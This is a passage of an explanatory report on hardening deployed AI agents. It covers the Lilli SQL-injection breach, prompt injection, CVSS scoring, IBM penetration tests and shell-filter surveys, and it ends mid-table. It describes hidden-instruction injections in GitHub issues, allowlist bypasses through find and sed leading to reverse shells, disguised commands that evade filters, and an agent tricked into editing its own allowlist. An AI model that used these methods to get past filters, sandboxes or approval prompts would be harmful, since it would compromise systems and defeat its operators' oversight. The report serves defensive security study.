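# Security hardening of AI agents in production: how vulnerabilities are found, classified and fixed

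## What a deployed agent consists of, and how security flaws are normally handled

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, over several steps. It may look up an order, change a file or send an email. Companies now run agents in customer support, software development and office work. Hardening an agent means reducing the ways somebody can attack it and the harm a successful attack can do. Much of this is ordinary software security, because most of what surrounds the model is ordinary software, including web servers, databases, passwords and third-party code. The rest deals with risks from the model itself, which chooses its next action based on text that may include writing by strangers.

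The reported breach of McKinsey's AI platform in February 2026 almost entirely involved the ordinary part of the system. The platform, Lilli, is the consulting firm's internal system for chatting with models, analysing documents and searching its research. CodeWall, a start-up, published the first-hand account, *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, on 9 March. CodeWall sells automated security testing, so the post is also an advertisement.

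According to that account, CodeWall's attack agent found public documentation for Lilli's programming interface. The documentation listed more than 200 endpoints (addresses to which programs send requests), 22 of which required no login. The agent found an SQL injection flaw in one of those 22, which wrote users' search queries to the database.

Programs use the language SQL to send commands to databases. In an SQL injection, a program builds a command by pasting in text from a user, and the database executes any SQL which that text contains. The standard defence is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the fixed command and the user's values separately, so that the database never executes a value as a command. Lilli's developers had done this for the values. But the requests came in JSON, a format in which every value has a field name, and the program pasted the field names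 straight into the command. The database's error messages repeated those names, and over fifteen attempts they revealed enough of the command's structure for the agent to extract live data. ZAP, a widely used free scanner, had missed the flaw. D'Angelo, who co-founded Promptfoo, a company that sells tests for AI applications, points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that parameters do not protect the names of tables and columns the way they protect values. A developer can therefore follow the usual advice and still leave this gap.

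How much the attack agent reached is disputed. CodeWall reports that it had read and write access, and reached 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. McKinsey confirmed a vulnerability in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) and wrote that it had fixed it "within hours". It added that its investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data. A person close to McKinsey, quoted in the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, said the files were stored separately and were "never at risk", although CodeWall had described direct download links.

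An independent commentary, *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), distinguishes between data that an attacker could have reached, data that the attacker opened, and data that verifiably left the system. CodeWall's figures mostly cover data that could have been reached, while McKinsey's denial is about whether data was opened, so both may be true. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof to settle the matter.

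The flaw in Lilli put more than stored data at risk. According to CodeWall, McKinsey kept the system prompts, the standing instructions that shape every answer, in the same database, and the injection allowed writing to it. Someone with that access could have changed what Lilli told more than 40,000 staff without editing any code. CodeWall does not report having changed any prompt. As noted in the commentary, its claim that such a change leaves no log trail is too strong, because audit logs and version histories can record it. The evidence fits D'Angelo's reading that the entry point was an old kind of flaw and that the AI layer increased what an intruder could do with it.

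### One request through the production stack

The production stack is everything a deployed agent runs on: model, runtime, tools, plugins, memory, credentials, host and network. Suppose a shop has a support agent on its website, and a customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. Each layer that handles her request accepts something without checking it further, which security engineers call trust. Most layers also have some authority, meaning things they can do.

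Her message first reaches the runtime, the program around the model. The runtime takes her identity from her login and builds a prompt from the shop's system prompt, notes from her earlier conversations, descriptions of the available tools, and her message. It trusts the storage it loads the system prompt from. It also trusts the notes in memory, although they draw on customers' own words, and a false or hostile note will reappear in later prompts. The runtime has the widest authority of any layer because only it can carry out tool calls.

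The model receives the prompt as one long text and produces more text. It can't access the payments system directly, but it can write tool calls, which are requests for the runtime to do something. For example, it might write one call to look up order 1182 and then another to refund 40 euros. Anything in the prompt can influence which calls the model writes.

The runtime checks permissions before it carries out a model's request, and the check's reliability depends largely on where its information comes from. If the runtime takes the customer's identity from the login, a request for another customer's order returns nothing. But if it takes the customer number from the tool call, anyone who can get the model to write a different number can read someone else's order. CodeWall reports that a similar flaw in Lilli let CodeWall's agent read individual employees' search histories.

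The refund tool then contacts the payments system with a credential, typically a secret key, and the payments system accepts requests from anyone who holds the key. Because the tool serves every customer, the key usually covers every customer's payments, so a tool call to refund one woman for a cracked kettle is made with access to all of them.

The agent checks the delivery with a plugin from a parcel company. The runtime trusts the plugin's code and runs it, often with the runtime's own permissions. It also copies the plugin's description of itself into the prompt. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, lists both the code and the description as places where an attacker can plant malicious content.

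All of this runs on a host, a physical or virtual machine. Any program started under the agent's account can open any file the account can, perhaps including the one that holds the keys, unless a sandbox restricts this access. Outgoing traffic travels over the network, and without egress control (rules on which outside addresses the system may contact), an agent that has read customer data can send it to any server on the internet.

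Kim and colleagues describe such designs along seven dimensions: how far the agent's inputs can be trusted, how sensitive its data are, who sets the workflow, which actions it may take, and what memory, tools and user interface it has. More freedom along any of these dimensions tends to make the agent more useful and gives attackers more opportunities. The support agent has fairly wide freedom on most of them, since it reads whatever customers send, plans its own steps and moves money.

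### Instructions and data in one channel

Suppose the customer attaches a letter that she believes came from the parcel company, and it contains an instruction for support systems to refund the last ten orders to a new account. If the model writes those tool calls, the letter's author has carried out a prompt injection, an attack in which text makes a model follow the attacker's instructions. This injection is indirect because the instructions were in content that the agent read, and the attacker never needed access to the agent. In a direct injection, the attacker puts the instructions into the user's input.

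The cause is how a language model receives its input. The runtime joins the system prompt, the message and the letter into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process, with markers where each part begins. The model computes the next token from the whole sequence. Developers train it to give the system prompt more weight than a letter, and this often works, but it is a learned tendency, and nothing in the model blocks a sentence in the letter from affecting which tool call it makes. A complete block would also make reading the letter pointless, because its contents have to influence the answer.

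In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may never be completely fixable. Engineers who know SQL injection tend to expect a similar fix. A database engine treats commands and values differently, and parameterised queries enforce that difference, which is why SQL injection is now rare on websites. It still occurs, as Lilli shows, but the fix is known. A language model doesn't treat commands and values differently, so there is no such difference to enforce.

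He prefers to compare the model with a "confused deputy", a security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable".

So the firmest protection is ordinary code outside the model, because the limits it sets hold whatever the model outputs. Filters that look for known attack phrases fail because an attacker can keep rephrasing. Training the model and marking outside text as data make attacks less likely to succeed, and developers can measure by how much. David C passes on a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. In the shop, the runtime would withhold the refund tool as long as the letter is in the prompt,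 or pass the refund to an employee. This is less convenient, and some attacks will still get through. Someone at the shop has to accept this residual risk, and David C adds that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate it.

### From discovery to installed fix

Software makers and researchers have a settled routine for ordinary flaws. A researcher, the maker's own staff, a scanner or sometimes an attacker finds the flaw. A well-meaning finder reports it privately and withholds the details while the maker works on it, commonly for up to ninety days. The maker reproduces the problem, and then the maker or another authorized body assigns a CVE, the public identifier for that vulnerability. The record usually also gives a CWE, an entry in the public catalogue of kinds of weakness, such as CWE-89 for SQL injection or CWE-862 for missing authorization. Administrators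 use the CVE to find out whether they run the affected software, and developers can use the CWE to look for the same mistake elsewhere in their code.

The flaw then receives a severity score and a fix in a new version, and an advisory lists the affected versions, the severity and the fixed version. Each machine stays vulnerable until the person in charge of it installs the update, and in the meantime attackers can use the advisory to find the flaw. Keeping up with updates can be a lot of work for users. OpenClaw, an agent framework, has accumulated hundreds of advisories.

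The process was shorter for Lilli's flaw because McKinsey runs the system for its own use, so no outside users had to install a fix. CodeWall's timeline dates the discovery to 28 February and the first email to McKinsey to 1 March. On 2 March, McKinsey's head of security asked for the evidence, and the firm patched the endpoints that had required no login, took its development environment offline and blocked public access to the documentation. CodeWall disclosed the flaw publicly a week later.

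*CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* describes the nine days from discovery to publication as a short time for a full forensic review, a search for variants of the same mistake, and a check on whether anyone else had already exploited the flaw. The commentary also gives reasons to doubt that CodeWall had permission. A penetration test is done with the owner's authorisation, but CodeWall relied on McKinsey's public disclosure policy, and nobody has confirmed that this policy covered Lilli's production systems.

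### Working out a severity score

Most advisories include a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST, a US non-profit, owns. The current version, 4.0, dates from November 2023, but version 3.1 scores are still common and their arithmetic is easier to follow.

The base score describes the flaw itself under a reasonable worst case and leaves out the circumstances of any one installation. An analyst answers four questions about exploitation: how far away the attacker can be, how complex the attack is, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether a user has to take part. Three more questions concern the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, called scope, is whether the damage crosses into systems under a different security authority. Each answer about exploitation and loss has a fixed weight.

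Take a flaw that an attacker can exploit over the network, reliably, without an account and without anybody's help, and that exposes all the data, allows any change and can shut the service down. The weights are 0.85 for network access, 0.77 for low complexity, 0.85 for no privileges and 0.85 for no user interaction, and each of the three total losses counts 0.56. With damage that stays within one security authority, the formulas in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, a page of the US standards institute, give:

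Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Scores are always rounded up to the next tenth, so the sum of 9.76 gives a score of 9.8. If a user must click on something first, the last weight falls from 0.85 to 0.62, which lowers exploitability to 2.84, the sum to 8.71 and the score to 8.8. That moves the flaw from the "critical" band, which begins at 9.0, to "high", and organisations often set repair deadlines by band. Lilli's flaw, as CodeWall describes it, fits the 9.8 profile, though neither side has published a score.

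CVSS scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation*, a draft from 2022, found that the equation's results differ by an average of 0.13 points from the judgement of the experts who maintain CVSS. This measures agreement with expert opinion, not with observed harm. Disagreement over the inputs can change a score by much more. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025) compares the institute's ratings with those of HiddenLayer, an AI security company. For CVE-2024-24590, HiddenLayer thought the attacker needed low privileges, which gives a score of 8.0, while NIST's analyst thought the attacker needed none, which gives 8.8.

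### Who is the user when the agent clicks

One of those inputs, user interaction, is hard to fill in for an agent. FIRST's text for version 3.1 defines it as the participation of a human user other than the attacker, but then extends it to a separate user "or user-initiated process". Suppose the support agent follows a link in a customer's message to a page that contains an injection. The wording seems to allow two answers. If only human participation counts, the answer is "none" and the score is 9.8, because no human besides the attacker did anything. If the agent counts as a process that the shop started, the answer is "required" and the score is 8.8, because the attack needs the agent's participation.

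CERT/CC's *User Interaction*, a page from a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, gives both the older definition and the newer three-value one used in CVSS 4.0. In the newer version, "none" means no interaction from any *human* user other than the attacker, "passive" covers limited, involuntary interaction, and "active" covers specific, conscious acts. The sensible test is what a person has to do for the attack to succeed, regardless of what the software opens by itself. An agent that works through an inbox overnight needs no human, so "none" applies. An employee who asks an assistant to summarise her mail, with a malicious message among it, is probably a passive participant, and a developer who approves a harmful tool call is probably an active one.

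Whether an attack requires a click affects more than its score, because the click used to give a wary person a chance to stop it. Kim and colleagues cite EchoLeak, in which a malicious document in a company email caused an AI system to send a user's data to the attacker's server without any user interaction.

Other CVSS inputs are also hard to set. Rating attack complexity "low" assumes that the attacker can expect repeatable success, but an injection may work on one attempt and fail on the next. An analyst who chooses "high" for that reason gets a score of 8.1, while one who chooses "low" gets 9.8. The score rises to 10.0 if the analyst keeps "low" but decides that the agent's tools spread the damage to systems under another authority. *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, published by the bug-bounty company Intigriti, argues that ordinary CVSS can handle cases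 such as an injection that causes a customer-service chatbot to misuse its order-lookup tool. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has instead drafted an extension of CVSS 4.0 for agents. Ordinary CVSS can produce a score for the chatbot, but the score should be accompanied by the reasons for it, because analysts' choices can change it by nearly two points.

### Two questions for any repair

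A score helps a team decide how urgently to act but gives no information about the repair. To assess the repair, the team needs to know whether it removed the cause and whether anyone checked that it worked.

The company behind LiteLLM, an open-source tool popular with AI developers, only partly fixed a security flaw. In May 2026 it accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running agents. It noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October an attacker used the key to gain control of LiteLLM's code repositories and distributed a version that stole users' credentials. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads of that version. If the company had tried to log in with the old key in May, it would have found that the key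 still worked.

For Lilli, there is clearer evidence that the fix was checked than that it removed the cause. CodeWall says that it verified the patch to the open endpoints and that all issues were confirmed as fixed before it published, but it does not describe the tests. Neither CodeWall nor McKinsey mentions changing the code that pasted field names into SQL or moving the system prompts to separate storage. McKinsey may well have done both. If it only added a login requirement, any employee with an account could still reach the same injection flaw.

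## Two penetration tests of proprietary agents by IBM Research

CodeWall attacked Lilli from outside and without clear permission, so much about how the system was built stayed unknown. IBM researchers had a closer view of two proprietary agent products in 2025. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes their tests of an assistant that resolves bug reports on GitHub and a platform on which users build their own agents. Earlier research had mostly examined open-source agents, because anyone can read their code. The testers found familiar weaknesses and ran their own commands on the servers of both products, even though proprietary software usually goes through stricter coding rules and security reviews.

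The paper, published in May 2026, names neither the products nor their owners. The team tests both internal and external systems, so the products may be IBM's own. For the GitHub assistant, the testers received the application's code and a diagram of its infrastructure, and they attacked a copy in an isolated pre-production environment. They write that access to the code saved time, but that a determined attacker could have learned much the same from the assistant's responses. The team picked these two cases from its regular work, and two are too few to show how common such flaws are in commercial agents.

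### From a hidden instruction to cloud storage

GitHub is a site where developers keep code in repositories. An issue is a bug report or request that people can comment on in a repository. A developer starts the assistant by adding a special tag to an issue. The assistant copies the repository, and one or more agents read the issue and look for the faulty code. A judging step picks one diagnosis, by majority vote or with another language model, and the assistant posts it as a comment. If the developer has turned on editing, more agents write a fix, which arrives as a comment or as a pull request, a proposed change that a developer can accept or reject.

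Eykholt and colleagues assumed two kinds of attacker. A "contributor" can read a repository and open issues but cannot change code, and has to wait for someone else to apply the tag. An "owner" can change code and apply tags in one repository, and wants to reach the assistant's servers or other people's repositories.

The contributor's attack starts with instructions that the testers hid in a GitHub issue, inside a link with no visible text. GitHub issues are written in Markdown, which uses ordinary characters to mark formatting, and such a link appears on the page as blank space. A developer reading the page saw a normal bug report, but the assistant received the raw text, including the instructions.

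The assistant also trusted issues too readily. It compared the error messages in a report with the code without trying to reproduce the bug, and when the two disagreed, it often treated the report as correct. An attacker could therefore invent an error and tell the assistant to alter its own copy of the code until it matched the error. The real repository did not change, but the assistant then proposed a fix based on the altered copy, and the attacker could use this to get a new vulnerability into the proposal. Failed attempts also helped the attacker, because the assistant still posted detailed comments. Anyone could use the assistant, so an attacker could practise on a private repository before attacking a real target.

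The same hidden text could give an attacker access to the assistant's servers. The agents ran commands through a terminal tool, which the developers had restricted to an allowlist of permitted commands. They had compiled the list from commands that agents often used in benchmark tests, leaving out obviously dangerous ones such as the command for deleting files. The tool also refused certain options and did not let commands redirect their output into a file. But the list included `find`, which searches for files, and `sed`, which edits text, and both can start other programs. The developers had banned the best-known `find` option for doing this but missed a lesser-known one, and they had not blocked the equivalent feature of `sed`. An instruction in an issue could make the assistant use either command to start a program of the attacker's choice, which is remote code execution.

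From there the testers opened a reverse shell, a connection that the compromised machine makes to the attacker's server and that lets the attacker run commands on the machine. The assistant ran in a container, a packaged environment with its own files and processes that shares the host's operating system. The container could reach outside servers and internal resources, including cloud storage that held copies of the repositories subscribed to the assistant. Someone with permission only to open an issue on one project could therefore access the code of other projects. The paper does not include the number of accessible repositories, and the test copy may have held few.

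A repository owner could more easily put a malicious script in the repository and tell the assistant to run it. Since the assistant was open to the public, an attacker could presumably install it on their own repository and apply the tag there, without needing a victim to approve anything.

### A platform meant to run code

The agent-building platform added a library of tools to an existing chat playground. Users could assemble an agent, try it out and publish it at a randomly generated public address. One tool was a Python interpreter, and another let users build their own tools by describing the input and supplying the Python code. The testers assumed the attacker was an ordinary user with legitimate access, and looked for ways that user's code could reach things outside the user's own agent. They excluded attacks in which a user simply publishes a harmful agent, because that is not a flaw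 in the platform.

The product was designed to run users' code, so the fix could not be to block it. The platform's developers had imposed few restrictions because they assumed users would add safeguards before putting an agent into production. Those safeguards might protect the users of a finished agent, but they don't protect the servers on which everyone's experiments run. When the testers asked for code that would open a reverse shell, the model flagged it as potentially unsafe but still wrote and ran it. The tool builder also had a debugging page that ran the user's code without involving the model.

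The flaws were in the container and its surroundings. The container had no egress control, barely restricted system calls (the requests that programs make to the operating system), and had access to sensitive resources of the host. It also contained SSL root certificates, internal system metadata, and settings that gave the addresses of internal services. An intruder could use these to find the next target inside the company's network, though Eykholt and colleagues do not report having done so.

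The container's storage also persisted after the session ended. The testers found data from earlier runs in later containers, which created a risk that one user could read another's files. Deleting the leftover certificates or blocking outgoing connections would not have fixed this, so it needed a separate repair.

### Approval by a person

After the tests, the researchers asked the development teams which protections had been in place. The GitHub assistant's developers said that a user who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But the user consented before the assistant had chosen any action, and the page the user relied on did not show the attacker's text.

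Many coding agents ask for approval later and more often, before each command. The best evidence on how well this works comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company's coding agent, Claude Code, would stop asking about each command and have an automatic classifier judge it instead. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew as a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused. Another 110 got past both.

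The testers refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were working in a study environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers may take more care with their own code. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which ought to have made them more careful.

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of permission prompts in normal use. Most commands are harmless, so this alone is weak evidence that people approve without reading. The same users, however, reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work. Some of those plans were probably just unsatisfactory, but people evidently read some requests, and they seem to pay more attention to an occasional question about a whole plan than to the fiftieth question about a command.

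Even users who read prompts carefully face another problem, because the wording of a command doesn't limit its effects. Claude Code's manual mode asks before its file tools act outside the project folder, but Anthropic notes in its documentation that an approved command can still write anywhere the user's account can. Approval failed for lack of information in the case of the GitHub assistant, but in Anthropic's study most people approved the dangerous command even though it was on the screen.

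### Why filters on command text fail

The GitHub assistant's developers had also relied on matching commands against patterns. Agents usually run commands through a shell, a program that reads a line of text and carries it out. Before executing the line, the shell removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values, and runs any embedded commands to insert their output. If a filter checks the line before these changes, an attacker can get a forbidden command past it by writing the command so that the forbidden word appears only afterwards.

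Even a filter that predicted the rewriting perfectly would have to account for what every program on the machine can do. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, measured how far real filters fall short of this. They collected 1,709 denylists, or lists of forbidden commands, from GitHub projects that use the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. They used a language model to generate other commands that might have the same effect as the forbidden ones, then ran each in a sandbox to check. They examined seven file operations, such as reading, deleting and copying. Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that blocked it in one form missed at least one other command that performed it.

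A list would have needed 217 more commands on average to block file reading completely. The missing commands were mostly not obscure, since their short public help pages often named the operation. Some were little-known programs. Others have several uses, and Chen and Lin think developers left them off the list to keep them available for harmless work. The method may overstate the problem, because it infers what a developer wanted to block from what the list does block. A developer who blocks the usual delete command may just want to prevent accidents, although a single missing command is enough for an attacker to get around the list.

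An allowlist is normally safer than a denylist because it blocks programs its author never thought of. The GitHub assistant's allowlist failed too, because permission to use a command covers everything that command can do. It is not entirely clear how the filter worked. Eykholt and colleagues first write that it checked permitted commands for banned options, but later write that it skipped the denylist after finding a match on the allowlist, so a forbidden command could get through if it followed a permitted one. Either version would have been unsafe with `find` and `sed` on the allowlist.

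A command that looks harmless can still run an attacker's code. A build tool, for instance, runs whatever steps a project file specifies, and an attacker may have written that file. *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes eight flaws that the security company Manifold reported in seven coding agents. In each, a repository's settings for Git, the version-control program, named a command that ran without an approval prompt. Four of the flaws had no patch when the article appeared.

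An agent may be able to change the filter itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph that could edit its own settings file. An attacker could use prompt injection to get Amp to add a malicious command to its allowlist. The paper proposes preventing agents from changing such files and requiring a person to approve any change.

### GuardFall, a survey of eleven open-source agents

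In June 2026, *GuardFall*, a survey by the AI security vendor Adversa AI, found the same weakness across much of the open-source field. It covers eleven popular agents that run shell commands. For each agent with a filter, the researchers took the filter's matching code and tested it on commands disguised in five general ways. Four exploit the way the shell rewrites commands or its ability to pass text from one program to another, and the fifth uses a different command with the same destructive effect. The researchers then attacked the running agents, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, and checked whether a marker file had changed.

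Adversa AI concludes that ten of the eleven leave the path to the shell open. The ten are quite different cases, however.

| Protection | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the raw text with forbidden patterns | Hermes, opencode, Goose | Nearly all disguised commands passed: 16 of 16 for opencode, 22 of 23 for Goose |
| Splits the command into words before comparing | Cline (optional setting), Roo-Code | 2 of 13 passed for Cline, 4 of 18 for Roo-Code |
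| No filter, a person approves each command or script | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once automatic approval is on |
| Runs commands in a disposable container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Safe by default, no protection after the user switches the container off |

Only five of the ten agents have a filter that disguised commands can bypass. The finding for OpenHands and SWE-agent is that a container doesn't protect the host when the agent runs outside it.

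An attack also works only if the model writes the harmful command and nobody stops it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused when the testers asked for a destructive command outright, but wrote the same command when it looked like a routine step in a project. The command then ran unhindered only if the user had turned on automatic execution or turned off the container. SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks* calls GuardFall complex to exploit and mentions the same conditions. But these conditions are common, since companies often run coding agents on servers that build and test each change automatically, where nobody is present to answer an approval prompt.

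Continue was the agent that resisted. Its filter splits a command into words the way the shell will, so quotation marks can't disguise the command. If a word contains a variable, the filter asks the user instead of guessing the value. It extracts embedded commands and applies the same rules to them, and it asks the user before text is passed to a program that would execute it. It also blocks a fixed list of destructive commands, even if the user has permitted them. None of 21 disguised commands got through without a question to the user. Some gaps remain, such as commands embedded in quoted text and harmful options of ordinary programs.

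Continue's filter asks the user when it is unsure about a command, whereas the pattern filters let through anything they don't recognise. Adversa AI acknowledges that developers therefore have to confirm several harmless commands per session, which makes automatic modes tempting. Continue's command-line version has such a mode, which ignores the verdict "ask the user". With it on, 18 of 24 test commands ran or would have run, and only the six on the fixed list stayed blocked.

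That result fits poorly with Adversa AI's claim that a filter of this kind is the only sound always-on defence. Nous Research, which makes Hermes, expects much less from filters. Its *Secure Hermes on a Work Machine* describes forbidden-command rules as "a guardrail against an honest-but-wrong agent" and advises users who need to contain a hostile one to run it in an isolated environment. The IBM tests support this view, since a properly closed container would have limited the damage from any command that got past the filter. Adversa AI is right, though, that containers protect nothing already inside them. If an agent works in a container with the developer's real code and passwords, an attacker can take both.

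The difference affects how the makers record and repair these flaws. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-9367 Detail* lists a command-injection flaw in the function that Hermes uses to detect dangerous commands. This may be the flaw that prompted the GuardFall survey. Because the CVE covers only that flaw, the maker can add the missing pattern and close the record, though commands disguised in other ways may still get past the function.

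### Reliance on existing cloud security

Finally, the developers assumed that their cloud infrastructure was secure enough for agents because it had logging and monitoring and had already hosted other applications. An ordinary web application offers a fixed set of functions, and a burst of strange requests from an unknown address stands out. But an agent writes new commands in response to outside text and runs them from within the company's network. During the tests, the malicious activity came from a trusted internal service, and the monitoring raised no alarm.

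The logs would also have been of limited help afterwards. Conventional logging records what a program does to files and network connections, but the systems did not always record the agent's sequence of reasoning, actions and results. An investigator could have seen that the assistant opened a connection but not been able to trace it to a blank-looking link in a bug report.

### Recommended controls and the missing repair record

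Eykholt and colleagues recommend four groups of controls, starting with the sandbox. The agent's code should run under an account with few permissions, in a container that has no unnecessary programs, certificates or settings and can contact only approved addresses. The operating system should enforce these limits. Claude Code's optional sandbox works this way, and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* specifies that the limits also cover any program that a command starts. Such a sandbox would therefore have restricted the programs that `find` and `sed` launched.

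The researchers consider access permissions based only on a user's role too coarse for an agent. They want each tool call checked against the circumstances, including who the user is, who owns the repository and how sensitive the data are. Such a check would have prevented an issue in one repository from leading the assistant to copies of another. Rules in the operating system should also keep agents and tools from accessing unauthorised files, even when a malicious instruction has succeeded.

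They also recommend checking the agent's inputs and outputs. This includes looking for hidden instructions in incoming text, checking each tool call against a fixed format and a policy, and removing passwords and internal files from the output. Giving the model only the text visible to a person on the page would have blocked the empty link attack, but not an instruction in plain view. Searching for typical injection phrases can only supplement the other controls. Their last recommendation is to log the agent's own steps in enough detail to explain its actions.

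These recommendations follow from the findings, but the researchers did not repeat the attacks with the controls in place, so nobody has measured how much each control would have helped these two products. A useful check for the GitHub assistant would be to assume the filter has failed, start a program inside the container, and see whether it can reach an outside server or another customer's code. A check that only repeats the testers' original commands would pass as soon as someone banned the overlooked `find` option.

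Eykholt and colleagues promptly gave the responsible parties their findings and technical details to help with repairs, but they do not report whether or when anyone fixed the flaws. To see whether agent security had improved since 2025, they examined OpenClaw's code as of February 2026 rather than retesting the two products. They found that OpenClaw's main session still ran without a sandbox by default.

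## OpenClaw: hundreds of security advisories in one agent framework

OpenClaw's code, advisories and fixes are public, so its repairs are easier to follow than those in the two proprietary products that Eykholt and colleagues attacked. By mid-May 2026 the project had published 602 advisories.

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, started OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. After a trademark dispute, he renamed it twice in January 2026. It then spread quickly and had about 388,000 GitHub stars (user bookmarks) by 26 August, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). People install it on their own computers and send it instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram.

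### The parts of OpenClaw

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) is the fullest study of the framework's flaws. It divides the system into seven parts, and an incoming message can pass through all of them. Each messaging platform has a channel adapter, which receives the message and checks whether the owner has permitted the sender. The adapter hands the message to the gateway, the central server that authenticates the other parts and passes messages between them. The agent runtime builds the prompt, adding material from the memory system and installed skills, and sends it to the model provider.

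If the model replies with a tool call that requires running a command on the owner's machine, the gateway forwards the call to the local execution process. This process applies the command policy by analysing the command's text, comparing it with an allowlist and looking up earlier approvals. The command then runs in a container if the owner uses the sandbox, and otherwise directly on the host.

A skill is a folder of instructions for the model, sometimes with scripts. Owners can download skills from a public registry called ClawHub. Plugins are code that loads into the gateway, and OpenClaw's security policy treats them as trusted code with the same privileges as the rest of the program.

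### How many advisories there are

Suwansathit and colleagues count 470 advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 by 16 February. Another 150 followed before the end of the month, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first batch, and 247 more came in March and early April. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) count 602 advisories in GitHub's records up to 15 May, which they gathered as material for testing code scanners.

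More advisories have appeared since. For example, the security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, lists a plugin-loading flaw that OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.5.22. Radical Notion, a site that aggregates vulnerability data, gives a figure of 680, but this isn't an update of the 602 because it counts CVE records and includes related products such as a Windows companion program.

Early on, many OpenClaw flaws had a GitHub advisory but no CVE, because a maintainer can publish an advisory without requesting one. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026), an article for the security vendor Socket, describes an attempt to close the gap. VulnCheck, a company authorised to assign CVEs, listed 170 OpenClaw advisories that had none and asked to handle the assignment for all of them. One maintainer replied that GitHub's advisories were "fine at this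 stage". MITRE, which helps run the CVE programme, objected to VulnCheck claiming a whole batch. VulnCheck has supplied CVE records for individual flaws, including *CVE-2026-28464* (GCVE, 2026). Many companies' scanners look up only CVEs, so they would miss flaws that have only a GitHub advisory.

None of these totals measures how many flaws are still open. Jerry Gamblin, who runs an independent tracker of OpenClaw's advisories, added the fixed versions to it after researchers pointed out that readers could mistake an advisory for an unpatched flaw. The totals also count some flaws twice, because databases keep entries such as the withdrawn duplicate in GitLab's *Advisories for Nuget/Openclaw package*. A popular project attracts far more people looking for flaws than an obscure one, so 602 advisories do not show that OpenClaw is less secure than an agent with ten.

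### Stricter rules for reports

Because of the large number of reports, the project now asks more of the people who send them. On 8 February, OpenClaw asked in its *Security Policy* (2026) for steps to reproduce the flaw, an assessment of its impact and, if possible, a small demonstration. A later, much longer version requires eight items, including the affected component, demonstrated impact and advice on the repair. Reports that lack reproduction steps, demonstrated impact or repair advice get lower priority. The stated reason is the volume of findings from AI-driven scanners.

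Josh Lehman, one of the maintainers GitHub interviewed, describes contributors who used automated systems to search the project for issues and open hundreds of pull requests each. OpenClaw's founder, in a post on the project's blog, compares the situation with that of curl, a widely used data transfer program whose maintainers ended their bug bounty in January after too many reports that only sounded technical. The stricter rules probably save the maintainers a lot of time, but they also make it harder for users to report a real flaw if they can't say how to fix it.

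The maintainers have written instructions for an agent that helps sort the reports. According to SkillsMP's copy, *Security Triage*, the agent may recommend closing a report only if it duplicates a known one, is wrong about the released software, falls outside the policy, or concerns a flaw the project fixed before releasing any affected version. A fix in the development code is not enough while the latest release still has the flaw, which is a good rule because users run releases.

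### Where the flaws are and what they let an attacker do

Suwansathit and colleagues classify each advisory by its surface (the part of the system where the flaw is) and by the stage of an attack in which the flaw helps. They take five stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods: initial access, execution, credential access, privilege escalation (gaining wider permissions) and impact (the final damage). They add a sixth, context manipulation, in which text in the prompt changes the model's goal.

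| Surface | Advisories | Share | Stages of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% | Execution, credential access, privilege escalation |
| Message channels | 119 | 25.3% | Initial access, context manipulation |
| Command policy | 77 | 16.4% | Privilege escalation, impact |
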